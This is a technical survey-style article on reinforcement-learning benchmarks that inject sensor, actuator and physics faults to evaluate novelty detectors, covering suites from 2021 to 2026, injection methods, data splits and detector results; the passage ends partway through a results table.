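# Benchmarks that inject perturbations to test novelty detection in reinforcement learning

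## What a perturbation-injection benchmark is

A perturbation-injection benchmark tests novelty detectors in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. After training, an agent may meet conditions that were absent from its training, such as a failed sensor, a heavier load on a robot arm, or dust on a camera lens. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, observe that learned agents then tend to behave unpredictably without signaling uncertainty. A novelty detector is a second program that scores each step of the agent's run, giving more unusual steps higher scores, so that a person or an automated system can intervene. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution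 Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an autonomous car that parks itself at the side of the road.

Real breakdowns are hard to use as tests because they are rare and nobody can say exactly when they began, so researchers create their own. They train an agent in a simulator, let it run, and then inject a perturbation, which means altering what the agent observes or how the simulated world works from a known step onward. Because they know when the change began, they can label every step as normal or altered and score the detector's output against those labels.

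### One run with a failing sensor

CartPole is a small standard task in which the agent must keep a pole upright on a hinge on top of a cart. The agent has two actions, pushing the cart left and pushing it right. Four numbers describe the state: the cart's position, its velocity, the pole's angle and the speed at which that angle changes. The observation is what the agent receives about the state, which in unmodified CartPole is all four numbers exactly. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns an observation into an action. The transition function, also called the dynamics, is the simulator's rule for computing the next state from the current state and action. The states, actions, rewards and transition function together make up a Markov decision process (MDP).

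An episode is one run from start to finish. Gymnasium is a software library of such tasks. According to its documentation page *Cart Pole*, the agent earns one point per step, and the episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. Each step lasts 0.02 seconds, according to *package fehu*, a port of the task to the programming language OCaml that takes this constant from Gymnasium.

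Now suppose the angle sensor fails at step 80, 1.6 seconds into the run, and reports zero from then on. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) includes this fault in its suite as "sensor shutdown". A very simple detector could predict the next angle by adding the distance the pole should swing in 0.02 seconds to the last reported angle. Its score would be the gap in degrees between that prediction and the next report. The numbers below were worked out by hand for an imaginary run.

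| Step | True angle | Reported angle | Predicted angle | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 1.00° | 1.00° | 1.00° | 0.00 | 0 |
| 79 | 1.10° | 1.10° | 1.10° | 0.00 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.87° | 0.00° | 0.87° | 0.87 | 1 |
| 81 | 0.98° | 0.00° | 0.11° | 0.11 | 1 |
| 82 | 0.77° | 0.00° | −0.22° | 0.22 | 1 |
| 83 | 0.89° | 0.00° | 0.12° | 0.12 | 1 |

The benchmark needs only the last two columns. The score jumps at step 80 and then drops back, because from step 81 on the prediction starts from the false zero. The label stays at 1 throughout. A detector fitted to data would also make small errors on clean steps, and a single clean step scoring 0.15 would rank above steps 81 and 83.

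*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) expresses the same setup in symbols. The tester fits a detector on clean runs only. The detector then receives the states, actions and rewards from a new run of T steps, without access to the simulator, and returns a sequence of scores z₀, z₁, …, z₍T−1₎. The change begins at step t\*, called the onset, and the label y_t is 1 when t ≥ t\* and 0 before.

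The labels mark the steps at which the alteration is in force, even if it has no noticeable effect at some of them. One of the faults in OOD-RL-Bench acts only when a simulated spacecraft fires its main engine, yet every step after t\* is labeled 1. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, likewise point out that an agent may not encounter a change immediately, and that the change may show only after several actions. Probably no detector can achieve a perfect score on faults like these.

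### Why tests for image classifiers do not suffice

Much of the work on detecting unfamiliar inputs comes from image classification, where the tester trains a network on photographs of, say, cats and dogs, and then includes pictures of something else in the test. The network's answer to one picture has no influence on the next picture. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy helps to produce its own later inputs. The push at step 80 moves the cart, so the agent observes the moved cart at step 81. Mittag and colleagues base their argument for a separate kind of benchmark on this loop.

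In the CartPole run, the policy computes each push from a reading of zero. Eventually it pushes left where a working sensor would have made it push right, and from then on the cart and pole pass through states that the clean run would not have reached. The detector therefore scores a record that mixes the fault with the agent's response to it. That response can also reduce the reward, which fell from an average of 500 to 429 under sensor shutdown in Danesh and Fern's CartPole runs.

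The agent's own corrections can also hide the fault. Haider and colleagues strongly disturbed a CartPole agent's body and actions, and the agent corrected for this so well that it lost only 2% of its reward. The cart and pole mostly stayed in states familiar from training, and detectors that rated states alone, by density or distance, scored below chance.

Some faults leave every observation looking normal. If the sensors deliver each reading a few steps late, each reading is still a true state of a healthy run and is wrong only in combination with the action the agent has just taken. Benchmarks for ordinary time series preserve the order of events, but Mittag and colleagues note that they typically leave out the actions. The definition of novelty used for images, where a picture is out of distribution if it belongs to none of the classes the network knows, does not carry over because an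 agent has no list of classes. Several different policies may also be equally good for a given observation.

Because of this loop, the tester must also decide whether to inject the fault during the run or afterward. In online injection, the tester applies the fault while the agent is acting, as in the CartPole example above. In post-hoc injection, the tester lets a clean run finish and then edits the stored record. To simulate the dead sensor this way, the tester would write zeros over the angle column from step 80 on, while the rest of the record would still show the pole balancing. Danesh and Fern send corrupted observations to the policy and note that this changes the later course of the run. OOD-RL-Bench edits the record for sensor-type faults and uses online injection only for faults in the actions and the physics. Two suites can therefore include seemingly the same sensor fault but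 produce rather different data for the detector.

### Sensory and semantic anomalies

Nasvytis and colleagues sort anomalies by the part of the MDP they alter. A sensory anomaly, such as the dead angle sensor, changes the agent's observations but not the environment's transition function. A semantic anomaly, such as a heavier pole, changes the transition function, so the same action in the same state now leads to a different next state. The dead sensor still changes where the cart goes, but only by changing how the agent pushes it.

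Sensory and semantic changes can occur together. In a hailstorm, a self-driving car gets noisy camera images (sensory) and drives on a slippery road (semantic). Nasvytis and colleagues think a good detector should pick up both, and they call the combined task generalized out-of-distribution detection.

They took the pair of terms from image classification, where "semantic" refers to the class labels, and used "semantic" to refer to the transition function instead. Danesh and Fern had earlier made nearly the same distinction between "sensor-injected" and "dynamics-injected" anomalies. Haider and colleagues reserved "out-of-distribution" for semantic changes, arguing that methods for detecting sensor noise already exist. Nasvytis and colleagues object that this leaves no good name for detecting sensor faults, which much of the earlier work had studied.

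Haider and colleagues count altered actions, including those caused by faults in the agent's own motors, as semantic because actions influence how the state develops. If the policy outputs a command for a push and the cart receives half of it, the observations are still correct and the physics is arguably unchanged. But from the policy's perspective the same command now has a different result, which fits the definition based on the transition function.

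Beyond this pair, authors use terms loosely. Haider and colleagues and Nasvytis and colleagues both note that "anomaly detection", "novelty detection", "outlier detection" and "out-of-distribution detection" are used more or less interchangeably. For injected faults in reinforcement learning, all four terms name the same task. Some authors use narrower definitions. Zollicoffer and colleagues, for example, define a novelty as a sudden and permanent change, and exclude one-off sensor errors.

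### Kinds of detector

Most of the detectors that researchers run on these suites belong to one of six kinds, or combine two of them:

- **Distance or density of states:** the score is how far the current observation lies from the clean ones, or how sparse the clean data are around it.
- **Reconstruction error:** a network learns to compress and rebuild clean observations, and the score is how badly it rebuilds the current one.
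- **Next-state prediction error:** a model predicts the next state, usually from the present state and action, and the score is the size of the miss. PEDM, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model of Haider and colleagues, works this way.
- **Disagreement between models:** several models learn from the same clean data, and the score is the spread of their predictions.
- **Window statistics:** the detector summarises the last few steps by averages, spreads, correlations and the like, and rates the summary. DEXTER, from Nasvytis and colleagues, does this over ten steps.
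- **Cumulative tests:** a running sum collects small excesses over the normal level and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. CUSUM is the classic version, and testers often apply it to the scores of another detector.

These detectors can react differently to the dead sensor. A pole angle of zero is about the most ordinary reading in a well-balanced CartPole run, so a distance detector might give it a low score. A prediction detector catches the jump at step 80. A window detector probably needs a few more steps to detect that the reading has stopped changing.

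### The suites, 2021 to 2026

Before 2021, there was no common test for novelty detection in reinforcement learning. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) complain that earlier researchers had to build their own environments for each paper. They made many altered copies of three tasks, varying gravity in CartPole, for example, from a tenth to ten times its normal value. They ran a trained agent in each copy, kept the copies in which it failed, and tested whether detectors could distinguish those from the original. They don't describe introducing changes during an episode, so the procedure can't measure how quickly a detector responds when the environment changes.

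In the same year, Danesh and Fern added an onset, the point in a run when the perturbation begins. Their agent runs in the normal environment until a random step, when the environment switches to an altered version, and they label every time point. For each of seven environments, they recorded 10,000 clean runs, plus 1,000 altered runs for each type of fault. Later suites mostly keep this design.

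Haider and colleagues wanted more faults in the physics and harder robot tasks. One reason they gave was that Danesh and Fern had used only observation noise, but four of the eight faults in Danesh and Fern's 2021 paper alter the wind, the gravity or the agent's body. When Haider and colleagues ran PEDM on the older suite, they reported results for only the four sensor faults.

In 2024, Nasvytis and colleagues argued that earlier suites injected either noise that was independent from one step to the next or a constant change such as new gravity, and so missed errors that are correlated over time, such as those from a smudge on a lens. In their scenarios, noise is present from the start at constant strength, and the onset of the perturbation changes only how the noise is correlated over time.

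OOD-RL-Bench, from July 2026, states that it is not the first such benchmark. It offers a common protocol to which others can add new detectors and faults, and it presents its results, from one agent in one environment, as a worked example. In November 2026, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, by the same team (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), proposed a new detector and extended the work to six environments with ten separately trained agents in each. Only four of the nine faults in the July suite met their entry conditions in all six environments.

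| Suite | Environments | Types of fault | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danesh and Fern, 2021 | Acrobot, CartPole, LunarLander, Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2D | Four sensor faults, four changes to physics or body | Random step |
| Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021 | CartPole, Pendulum, Pong | Changed physics; corrupted images in Pong | None described; separate altered versions |
| Haider and colleagues, 2023 | CartPole, HalfCheetah, Reacher, Pusher | Body mass, external force, three changes to actions | Random step |
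| Nasvytis and colleagues, 2024 | CartPole, Acrobot, Reacher, an artificial time series | Noise that becomes correlated over time, in observations or states | Random step, at least five from either end |
| Mittag and colleagues, July 2026 (OOD-RL-Bench) | LunarLander | Five edits to the stored record, four online faults | Step 166 of 500 |
| Mittag and colleagues, November 2026 (extension) | LunarLander, Acrobot, HalfCheetah, Ant, Humanoid, MinAtar Breakout | Four faults common to all six; others where they qualified | One third of the way through |

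In every suite with an onset, the altered steps come after the clean ones, so a score that simply rises during an episode can look like a detection. The 2026 suites add a control for this.

The older suites remain in use, mostly to evaluate new detectors. Nasvytis and colleagues reran the disturbances of Haider and colleagues on CartPole and Reacher alongside their own scenarios. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, tested a detector that uses only two statistics on what they call the standard suites. Zollicoffer and colleagues instead used existing altered versions of grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots, switched to them partway through a run, and compared their method with the detector that Danesh and Fern had published with their benchmark.

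## Preparing the agent and the clean data

Before injecting perturbations, the tester trains an agent, stops its learning, records its runs in the unaltered environment, and divides these clean runs among several uses. Errors at this stage are easy to miss because the detector will still produce scores and the benchmark will compute a result from them.

### Training and freezing the policy

The agent needs to be good at its task, mainly so that its runs last. A poor CartPole agent might drop the pole after 40 steps, before a fault planned for step 80. Its clean runs would also be full of falls, so a detector fitted on them would treat falling as normal. Danesh and Fern therefore train a competent policy for each environment. They also avoid faults that make it crash right away, because a crash is trivial to detect and they want to test whether a detector can warn of one beforehand. The agent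 in OOD-RL-Bench plays LunarLander, where it lands a small spacecraft by firing one of three engines or none at each step. It earns about 230 points per episode, which Mittag and colleagues count as solving the task.

The tester then freezes the policy so its network no longer changes. If the agent kept learning, its behaviour would shift during the test, and a detector might respond to the learning instead of the fault. Any randomness should also be the same in clean and faulty runs. In their November study, Mittag and colleagues made 5% of actions random in the tasks with discrete actions and added small disturbances to the simulated robots' motion, in both clean and faulty runs.

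A clean run can contain noise, as long as the agent trained with it. Nasvytis and colleagues wanted noise to be present from the first step, so they trained a separate policy at each noise level until its reward settled. A policy trained without noise would have been in unfamiliar conditions even before the injected perturbation began. They chose noise levels at which the retrained agent lost about 1%, 25% or 50% of its reward. They left out noise in the underlying state of Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that the agent swings upward, because it tended to raise the reward.

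### Dividing the clean runs

The tester fits the detector on some clean runs, sets the alarm threshold on others, and keeps the rest for the test. These sets should not share episodes. Splitting by step can put neighbouring steps of the same episode, which are nearly identical, into different sets.

If the fitting and threshold sets overlap, the threshold is usually too low. A prediction network makes smaller errors on the runs it was fitted on than on new ones, so a threshold that produces few false alarms on the old runs will produce too many on new runs. If the fitting and test sets overlap, the clean test scores are too low, which inflates the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step scores above a randomly chosen clean one (0.5 is chance).

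The November study kept its data sets separate by using different random seeds for each, the numbers that fix a simulator's random choices. For each policy, Mittag and colleagues collected 30 clean episodes for fitting, 20 for setting the threshold and 20 for testing. They used another 20 to profile one detector's normal scores at each step of an episode. They set most thresholds so that 5% of clean calibration steps would exceed them. Alarm rates on clean steps were between 4.7% and 5.1% for 14 of the 15 detectors, close to the 5% expected from a sound split.

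The other designs are less clear on this point. OOD-RL-Bench uses one set of 30 clean episodes to prepare the detectors, and its description mentions held-out data only for PEDM's threshold. If the other detectors' thresholds were set on the same episodes the detectors were fitted on, they would raise alarms too readily and so appear to detect perturbations quickly.

In their test of DEEDEE, Aljaafari and colleagues describe episodes in which an anomaly begins partway through, then say they trained all detectors on 45 episodes "generated according to this procedure". Read literally, this means the training data contained the anomalies, and the detectors would have learned to treat some of them as normal. This may just be loose wording, since the protocol they follow fits detectors on clean data. They also tuned one DEEDEE setting on 100 further episodes without stating whether those were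 clean. If those episodes contained the test faults, DEEDEE had an advantage over detectors not tuned this way.

### How many episodes

| Study | Trained policies | Episodes for preparing detectors | Episodes for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danesh and Fern, 2021 | One per environment | 10,000 clean | 1,000 faulty per type of fault |
| Aljaafari and colleagues, 2025 | One per environment and noise level | 45 for fitting, 100 for tuning | 100, with a fault partway through |
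| Mittag and colleagues, July 2026 | One | 30 clean | 20 faulty per type of fault, each with a clean counterpart |
| Mittag and colleagues, November 2026 | Ten in each of six environments | Per policy: 30 for fitting, 20 for the profile, 20 for thresholds | Per policy: 20 clean, with faulty counterparts |

The amounts of clean data differ even more in steps than in episodes. Danesh and Fern's CartPole agent kept the pole up for all 500 steps of each episode, so their clean data for that task come to 5 million steps. Thirty LunarLander episodes of at most 500 steps give no more than 15,000.

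The amount of clean data needed depends on the detector. Some distance detectors estimate a covariance matrix, which records how each pair of state variables varies together. For the game Breakout, the November study starts from 1,600 binary pixel values, which would require a matrix with about 1.28 million distinct entries. The fitting set has at most 30,000 steps, so Mittag and colleagues compressed the pixels to 128 numbers, which leaves 8,256 entries. Networks that predict the next state probably gain more from extra data than a detector with two simple statistics does, so a ranking of detectors based on 45 episodes might not hold with 10,000.

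Nasvytis and colleagues split their held-out clean data in half. They compute DEXTER's average score on one half and set the alarm threshold on the other, aiming for false alarms in 1% of clean episodes. With only 20 calibration episodes, a single false alarm is a 5% rate, so a tester who wants a 1% rate per episode needs at least a few hundred.

### Why the policy is the unit of replication

Running more episodes with the same agent does not show whether a result holds for another agent. For example, two LunarLander policies trained by the same recipe from different seeds may both land safely, but one drops fast and brakes late while the other descends slowly. Because they visit different states, they produce different clean data for fitting a detector, and the same fault may stand out more with one policy than with the other.

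OOD-RL-Bench tests each fault on 20 episodes with 334 altered steps each, or 6,680 in total. All of these episodes use a single trained policy, so they provide only a sample of one for estimating how well a detector works on agents trained the same way. The confidence intervals come from resampling episodes, so they account for variation between episodes but not between training runs. OOD-RL-Bench lists the single policy as a limitation. Danesh and Fern's much larger data set has the same problem, with one policy per environment.

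In the November study, Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies per environment from ten preset seeds and did not replace any that performed badly. They repeated the whole procedure for each policy, including new clean runs, newly fitted detectors and new thresholds. They then averaged each detector's results within each policy, which gave each detector ten averages per environment, and resampled the policies 10,000 times to get a 95% interval.

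Some of these intervals are wide. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a detector based on the density of states had a mean AUROC of 0.77, with an interval from 0.72 to 0.82. That interval is for the average over ten policies, so the scores for individual policies must have varied more. On Acrobot, the same detector's interval was only 0.69 to 0.70. Testing a single policy would not have shown how much the scores varied between policies.

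In the same study's single-policy pilot, giving a detector the agent's actions as well as its states seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09. In the full study, the gain was 0.010. Adding policies may not explain the whole drop, because the baseline also changed. The pilot compared late steps with early steps of the same episode, whereas the full study used clean runs at the same step for comparison.

Replication takes a long time when the detector is slow to fit. Fitting DEXTER on 30 episodes took between 2 and 100 minutes depending on the environment, and the tester must refit it for every policy. Refitting the detector from several seeds on one policy's data takes less work, but it measures only the variation caused by randomness in the fitting.

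### Producing the faulty runs

Post-hoc injection starts from the saved states, actions and rewards of a clean run. The tester changes only the states in a copy, and the detector scores both versions.

For online injection, the tester starts the frozen policy from a chosen seed and switches the fault on at the onset. A sensor fault changes the observation before it reaches the policy, an actuator fault changes the action before it reaches the simulator, and a physics fault changes the next state. To get a clean counterpart, the tester must run the policy again from the same seed without the fault, and the two runs can diverge after the onset.

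The difference between injecting perturbations online and editing them into recorded data matters most for sensor noise. Suppose a lander is flying level when a noisy sensor reports a tilt of 15 degrees. If the noise is injected online, the policy fires a side engine to correct the tilt, which tilts the lander the other way. If the noise is added to the data afterward, the record shows the 15-degree tilt, but no engine fires and the lander continues its original flight.

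Danesh and Fern's suite, whose code is public as *Anomalous RL Environments*, feeds sensor noise to the policy as it runs, which lowers the rewards. The LunarLander agent's average reward fell from 213.5 to 185.8, and the HalfCheetah agent's fell from 2,821 to 2,101. Nasvytis and colleagues also add sensor noise online. The simulator computes the true next state, and the agent receives that state plus noise. OOD-RL-Bench instead edits recorded data, so the actions and the flight remain those of a healthy agent.

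Mittag and colleagues give two reasons for post-hoc injection. They consider it faithful when the fault can be written as a change to the recorded observations. They also argue that differences in the agent's response cannot explain differences between detectors, because every detector receives the same altered run. The second reason is weaker because they also store the online runs and give every detector the same ones. The main advantage of post-hoc injection is that any difference between the clean and faulty scores must come from the edit.

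The first reason is also too broad, since almost any sensor fault can be written as a change to the record. Whether the edit is faithful depends on whether the policy uses the faulty readings. If a bad data link corrupts only the monitor's copy and the agent's own sensors work, editing the record afterwards reproduces the fault exactly. If the agent reads the broken sensor, the edit is correct for the first altered observation but can be wrong from the next step on.

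OOD-RL-Bench simulates observation delay by replacing each recorded state after the onset with the state from up to ten steps earlier, leaving the actions unchanged. An agent that was really receiving delayed states would brake too late, overcorrect and perhaps begin to swing from side to side. The recording contains none of these mistakes, because it is a good landing with its states shifted in time. The best detector reached an AUROC of only 0.70 on this fault. A delay injected online, while the agent is acting, would probably be easier to detect because the agent's mistakes would take it into unusual states. It could also reduce the reward, which would let the tester check whether the alarm came before the reward fell.

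Post-hoc edits can also make a fault too easy to detect. An agent with a broken sensor acts on the faulty reading, so its action fits the reading in the record. A post-hoc edit changes the reading after the agent has acted, so the two may no longer match. A detector that scores states and actions together could pick up this mismatch, which would not exist on a real machine. The November study includes such a detector, and three of the four faults in its main comparison are post-hoc edits. A tester could measure the effect by applying the same noise values during the run and after it, using the same seed, and comparing the scores.

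Online injection is the only sensible choice for faults in the actions or the physics. If the tester changed "left engine" to "main engine" in a stored record, the states would still show what the left engine did. Mittag and colleagues therefore run these faults live, though they caution that the faults are stand-ins built for LunarLander. Their detectors score each run only after it ends, so the benchmark does not test a system that responds to alarms in real time.

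### Which action to log

When an actuator fails, the machine may execute a different action from the one the policy commands. For example, the policy may command the left engine while a stuck actuator fires the main engine again. If the log contains the command, PEDM predicts the effect of the left engine, compares it with a state produced by the main engine, and gives a high score. If the log contains the executed action, the prediction fits and the fault has little effect on the score. A detector that receives both actions can find the fault without a learned model by checking whether they are equal.

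Both 2026 studies give detectors the commanded action and store the executed action as metadata that the detectors do not use. Mittag and colleagues argue that this resembles a deployed machine whose ordinary logs do not show the fault. This is a reasonable default, but a robot that measures its motor positions would have more information.

The choice matters less for detectors that ignore actions. In OOD-RL-Bench, the density detector did best on the stuck actuator, with an AUROC of 0.92, because the repeated engine firing soon pushed the lander into unfamiliar states. Mittag and colleagues warn against treating this result as a diagnosis of the actuator. Danesh and Fern's trajectories contain only observations, so testing PEDM on their faults requires running the agents again and recording the actions.

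## Injecting sensor faults

To inject a sensor fault into an agent that takes numbers rather than images as input, the tester replaces the true reading s(t) with a false reading o(t) at every step from the fault's onset.

| Fault | Reported reading after the onset |
|---|---|
| Independent noise | o(t) = s(t) + e(t), where e(t) is a fresh draw from a normal distribution at every step |
| Shutdown | o(t) = 0 |
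| Random dropout | o(t) = 0 with probability 0.8 × severity, otherwise s(t) |
| Lost calibration | o(t) = c × s(t), with a constant c |
| Regime switch | average shifted by 2 × severity standard deviations, variance multiplied by 1 + 2 × severity |
| Frozen reading | o(t) = the last value before the fault |
| Delay | o(t) = s(t − k), the true reading from k steps earlier |
| Shuffling | the true readings from after the onset, in random order |
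| Correlated noise | o(t) = s(t) + n(t), where n(t) depends on earlier noise |

OOD-RL-Bench supplies the formulas for dropout, regime switching, delay and shuffling, with severity set between 0 and 1. Shutdown and lost calibration come from Danesh and Fern, who also include a slowly drifting sensor. Both suites include independent noise, but neither includes a frozen sensor.

### Independent noise

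Danesh and Fern chose the strength of each fault separately for each environment.

| Environment | Number of readings | Noise: mean | Noise: standard deviation | Lost calibration: multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| CartPole | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Ant | 28 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0 | 0.12 | 1.25 |
| Hopper | 15 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
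| Walker2D | 22 | 0 | 0.12 | 1.25 |

They alter at most 20% of the readings and pick new ones at random for each run. (In CartPole a single reading is already 25%, so the limit can't hold literally there.)

Some of these noise settings are very strong. If the noise is in the simulator's own units, noise on CartPole's pole angle has a standard deviation of 2 radians, almost ten times the 12-degree limit at which the episode ends. Acrobot reports its joint angles as sines and cosines, which lie between −1 and 1. Adding noise with mean 2 and standard deviation 2 to one of them produces an impossible value about three-quarters of the time. A range check could catch these values without a learned detector. The noise for HalfCheetah and Walker2D is far weaker and probably makes a better test.

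Mittag and colleagues add noise to all eight LunarLander readings. For each reading, the standard deviation of the noise is the severity times the reading's standard deviation over the clean run. At severity 0.5 this raises a reading's variance by only a quarter, so a detector that compares single readings with their usual range may detect little. But a lander's height and speed normally change smoothly, and the noise makes these readings jump at every step. The window-statistics detector reached an AUROC of 0.999, measured against the same steps of the clean run, and usually raised its alarm at the onset.

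Part of that score may be an artefact of adding noise to binary readings. Two of the eight readings are flags that equal 1 when a leg touches the ground and 0 otherwise. Noise turns them into values such as 0.2, which no contact switch outputs. A more realistic fault would leave the flags unchanged or flip them occasionally.

### Zeros, dropouts and frozen values

Under shutdown, *Anomalous RL Environments* holds a sensor reading at zero until the run ends. The effect on reward depends on what a zero reading normally indicates. In CartPole, a pole angle of zero means the pole is upright, while in LunarLander a height of zero means the lander is level with the landing pad. Danesh and Fern's LunarLander agent lost 42% of its reward, about three times the share lost in CartPole.

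The clearest sign of a sensor shutdown is the jump in readings when it begins. Danesh and Fern's main detector, a recurrent network that predicts later observations from earlier ones, did best on shutdown when it predicted one step ahead. When it predicted 10 or 20 steps ahead, its AUROC fell considerably, which they attribute partly to the score being spread over time.

For all sensor faults together, the average AUROC of Danesh and Fern's four prediction models was between 0.92 and 0.96 in every environment, compared with 0.77 to 0.83 for changes to the physics. The more detailed figures need some caution because they seem to conflict with the paper's text. The recurrent network averages 100% on the sensor faults in Acrobot, LunarLander and Ant, which is possible only with a perfect score on each fault, but Danesh and Fern also write that the same detector, at the same one-step horizon,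 did much worse on sensor drift than on the other sensor faults.

Random dropout in OOD-RL-Bench sets each reading to zero independently at each step, with probability 0.4 at severity 0.5. The two contact flags are already zero for most of a flight, so dropping them usually changes nothing. The chance that at least one of the other six readings drops out at a given step is 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%. The fault is therefore visible at nearly every step where it is active, and the window-statistics detector scored 0.998. Occasionally dropping a single sensor would be a much harder test.

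*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold et al., 2020) describes the Real-World RL suite, which can freeze a sensor at its last value or make it drop out and send a default value. The user sets the probability of a malfunction and the number of steps it lasts.

A frozen reading starts from a true value, so the jump at the onset is smaller than when a sensor drops to zero. In the hand-worked CartPole run, the angle was 1.10° at step 79 and 0.87° at step 80. At step 80, a sensor frozen at 1.10° gives a prediction error of 0.23°, while one that drops to zero gives 0.87°. Distance and density detectors may miss the frozen sensor, since its value was normal just before the fault. Repetition is the easiest clue, because a moving body in a simulator almost never produces exactly the same decimal number ten times in a row. A window detector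 that measures spread should therefore find the fault within its window length, unless the machine is standing still.

### Wrong scale and wrong level

Lost calibration multiplies a reading by a constant, which leaves values near zero almost unchanged. With CartPole's multiplier of 3, a pole angle of 0.1° becomes 0.3°, still an ordinary reading. Once the fault begins, every change in the angle appears three times as large, so the fault shows up when the pole moves. A detector that correctly predicts the true change is then off by twice that change. With the multiplier of 1.25 used for three of the robots, it is off by only a quarter of the change. The readings keep the same pattern over time, so statistics that ignore scale, such as correlations between successive values, cannot detect the fault.

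The nearest equivalent in OOD-RL-Bench is the regime switch, which shifts the average of the readings and widens their spread. At severity 0.5, the average shifts by one standard deviation and the variance doubles. This is an easy test for detectors that use only states, because the switch moves the readings out of the region they learned as normal. One of these, the density detector, scored 0.997.

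### True readings at the wrong time

Delay and shuffling both use only true readings from a fault-free run, but in OOD-RL-Bench one is among the hardest faults to detect and the other is among the easiest.

The delay in steps is ten times the severity, rounded up. With the maximum delay and an onset at step 166, the record shows the state of step 165 and then jumps back to the state of step 156. After that, the reported states follow each other smoothly again, ten steps late. The jump is therefore the only evidence of the fault for a detector that rates states or predicts them from earlier states alone. PEDM also uses the action, and the recorded action now belongs to a later state than the one reported beside it. But this mismatch doesn't affect the prediction when the lander takes the same action as it did ten steps earlier.

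This probably explains why even PEDM, which came first, had an AUROC of only 0.70. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of the delayed steps would also flag 85% of clean steps. At the threshold that was set, the alarm came on average 323 steps after the onset, out of a possible 334, so in most runs there was effectively no alarm.

For shuffling, Mittag and colleagues choose how many sensors to alter based on the severity, then reorder each one's values across the steps after the onset. Every sensor still reports the same set of values as in the clean run, so a histogram of them would not change. But the lander's height may now go from high to zero and back up to halfway in three steps, and it no longer fits the speed. The window-statistics detector scored 0.999 on this fault.

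Mittag and colleagues liken shuffling to crosstalk between sensors or a software error that mixes up signals. Shuffling imitates both poorly because it can replace the reading at step 200 with one from step 450, which has not happened yet. No live sensor can fail this way, and the tester can inject the fault only after the run. Swapping the channels of two sensors would be closer to the faults they describe and would also work online.

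### Borrowing faults from robustness suites

Robustness suites test whether an agent keeps performing under a fault, and they don't involve a detector. Their ready-made online faults still save testers work.

Besides stuck and dropped sensors, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues provide observation delays. A buffer between the simulator and the agent holds back each observation for a set number of steps, which they varied from 0 to 20. As the delays grew, performance fell about as much as it did under equally long action delays. The agent acts on the delayed observations in this closed-loop test, whereas OOD-RL-Bench adds the delay only to the recorded data.

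*Robust Gymnasium*, by Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), offers more than sixty tasks with a module that alters observations before they reach the agent. The module adds normal or uniform noise, or lets an adversary choose a false state. One built-in adversary is a large language model. In their HalfCheetah test, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15, close to Danesh and Fern's 0.12. They give sensor delay as one reason for including the module, but delayed, stuck or dropped readings are easier to find in the Real-World RL suite.

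One setting to check before testing a detector on either suite is whether the agent trained with the fault. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mostly report agents that learned while the delay or noise was present, so the fault is not new to them. Gu and colleagues offer a setting that applies the disturbance only after training, which is the right one for testing a detector. In their HalfCheetah test, agents lost more reward under this setting.

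The other setting is when the fault is active. Both suites allow intermittent faults, and Gu and colleagues ran attacks once every 100 or every 500 steps. If an attack alters one step in 100 and the tester labels every step after the onset as anomalous, about 99% of those labels are wrong. The tester should either keep the fault on from the onset to the end or record at each step whether it was active.

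### Noise that is correlated over time

In all the noise tests so far, the detector has to notice that noise has appeared. In the scenarios of Nasvytis and colleagues, it has to notice that existing noise has become correlated. They generate the noise with an autoregressive model, in which each value depends on earlier values:

Y(t) = μ + φ₁Y(t−1) + φ₂Y(t−2) + … + φₚY(t−p) + ε(t)

Here μ is a constant, the φ's are weights, and ε(t) is a new random number at each step, called the innovation. Before the onset the noise is white, Y(t) = ε(t), so successive values are unrelated. After the onset it follows one of two patterns. In 1-step correlation, Y(t) = φ₁Y(t−1) + ε(t), so an error that is high now will probably be high at the next step. In 2-step correlation, Y(t) = φ₂Y(t−2) + ε(t), so the even and odd steps form two separate series. The paper's illustration uses a weight of 0.95.

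They build three kinds of environment from this noise:

- **ARTS** (Autoregressive Time Series): the agent's single observation is the noise itself and the underlying state stays constant. There is no reward.
- **ARNO** (Autoregressive Noised Observation): the simulator computes the true next state and adds a separate noise series to each reading. This is a sensory anomaly.
- **ARNS** (Autoregressive Noised State): the simulator adds the noise to the true state before computing the next one. This is a semantic anomaly.

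In the table below, the ARNO and ARNS figures are averages over the light, medium and strong noise levels. The DEEDEE scores come from Aljaafari and colleagues, who did not test ARTS or Acrobot.

| Scenario | Correlation | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTS | 1-step | 0.51 | 0.89 | – |
| ARTS | 2-step | 0.50 | 0.83 | – |
| ARNO CartPole | 1-step | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| ARNO CartPole | 2-step | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
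| ARNO Acrobot | 1-step | 0.53 | 0.90 | – |
| ARNO Acrobot | 2-step | 0.54 | 0.86 | – |
| ARNO Reacher | 1-step | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| ARNO Reacher | 2-step | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| ARNS CartPole | 1-step | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
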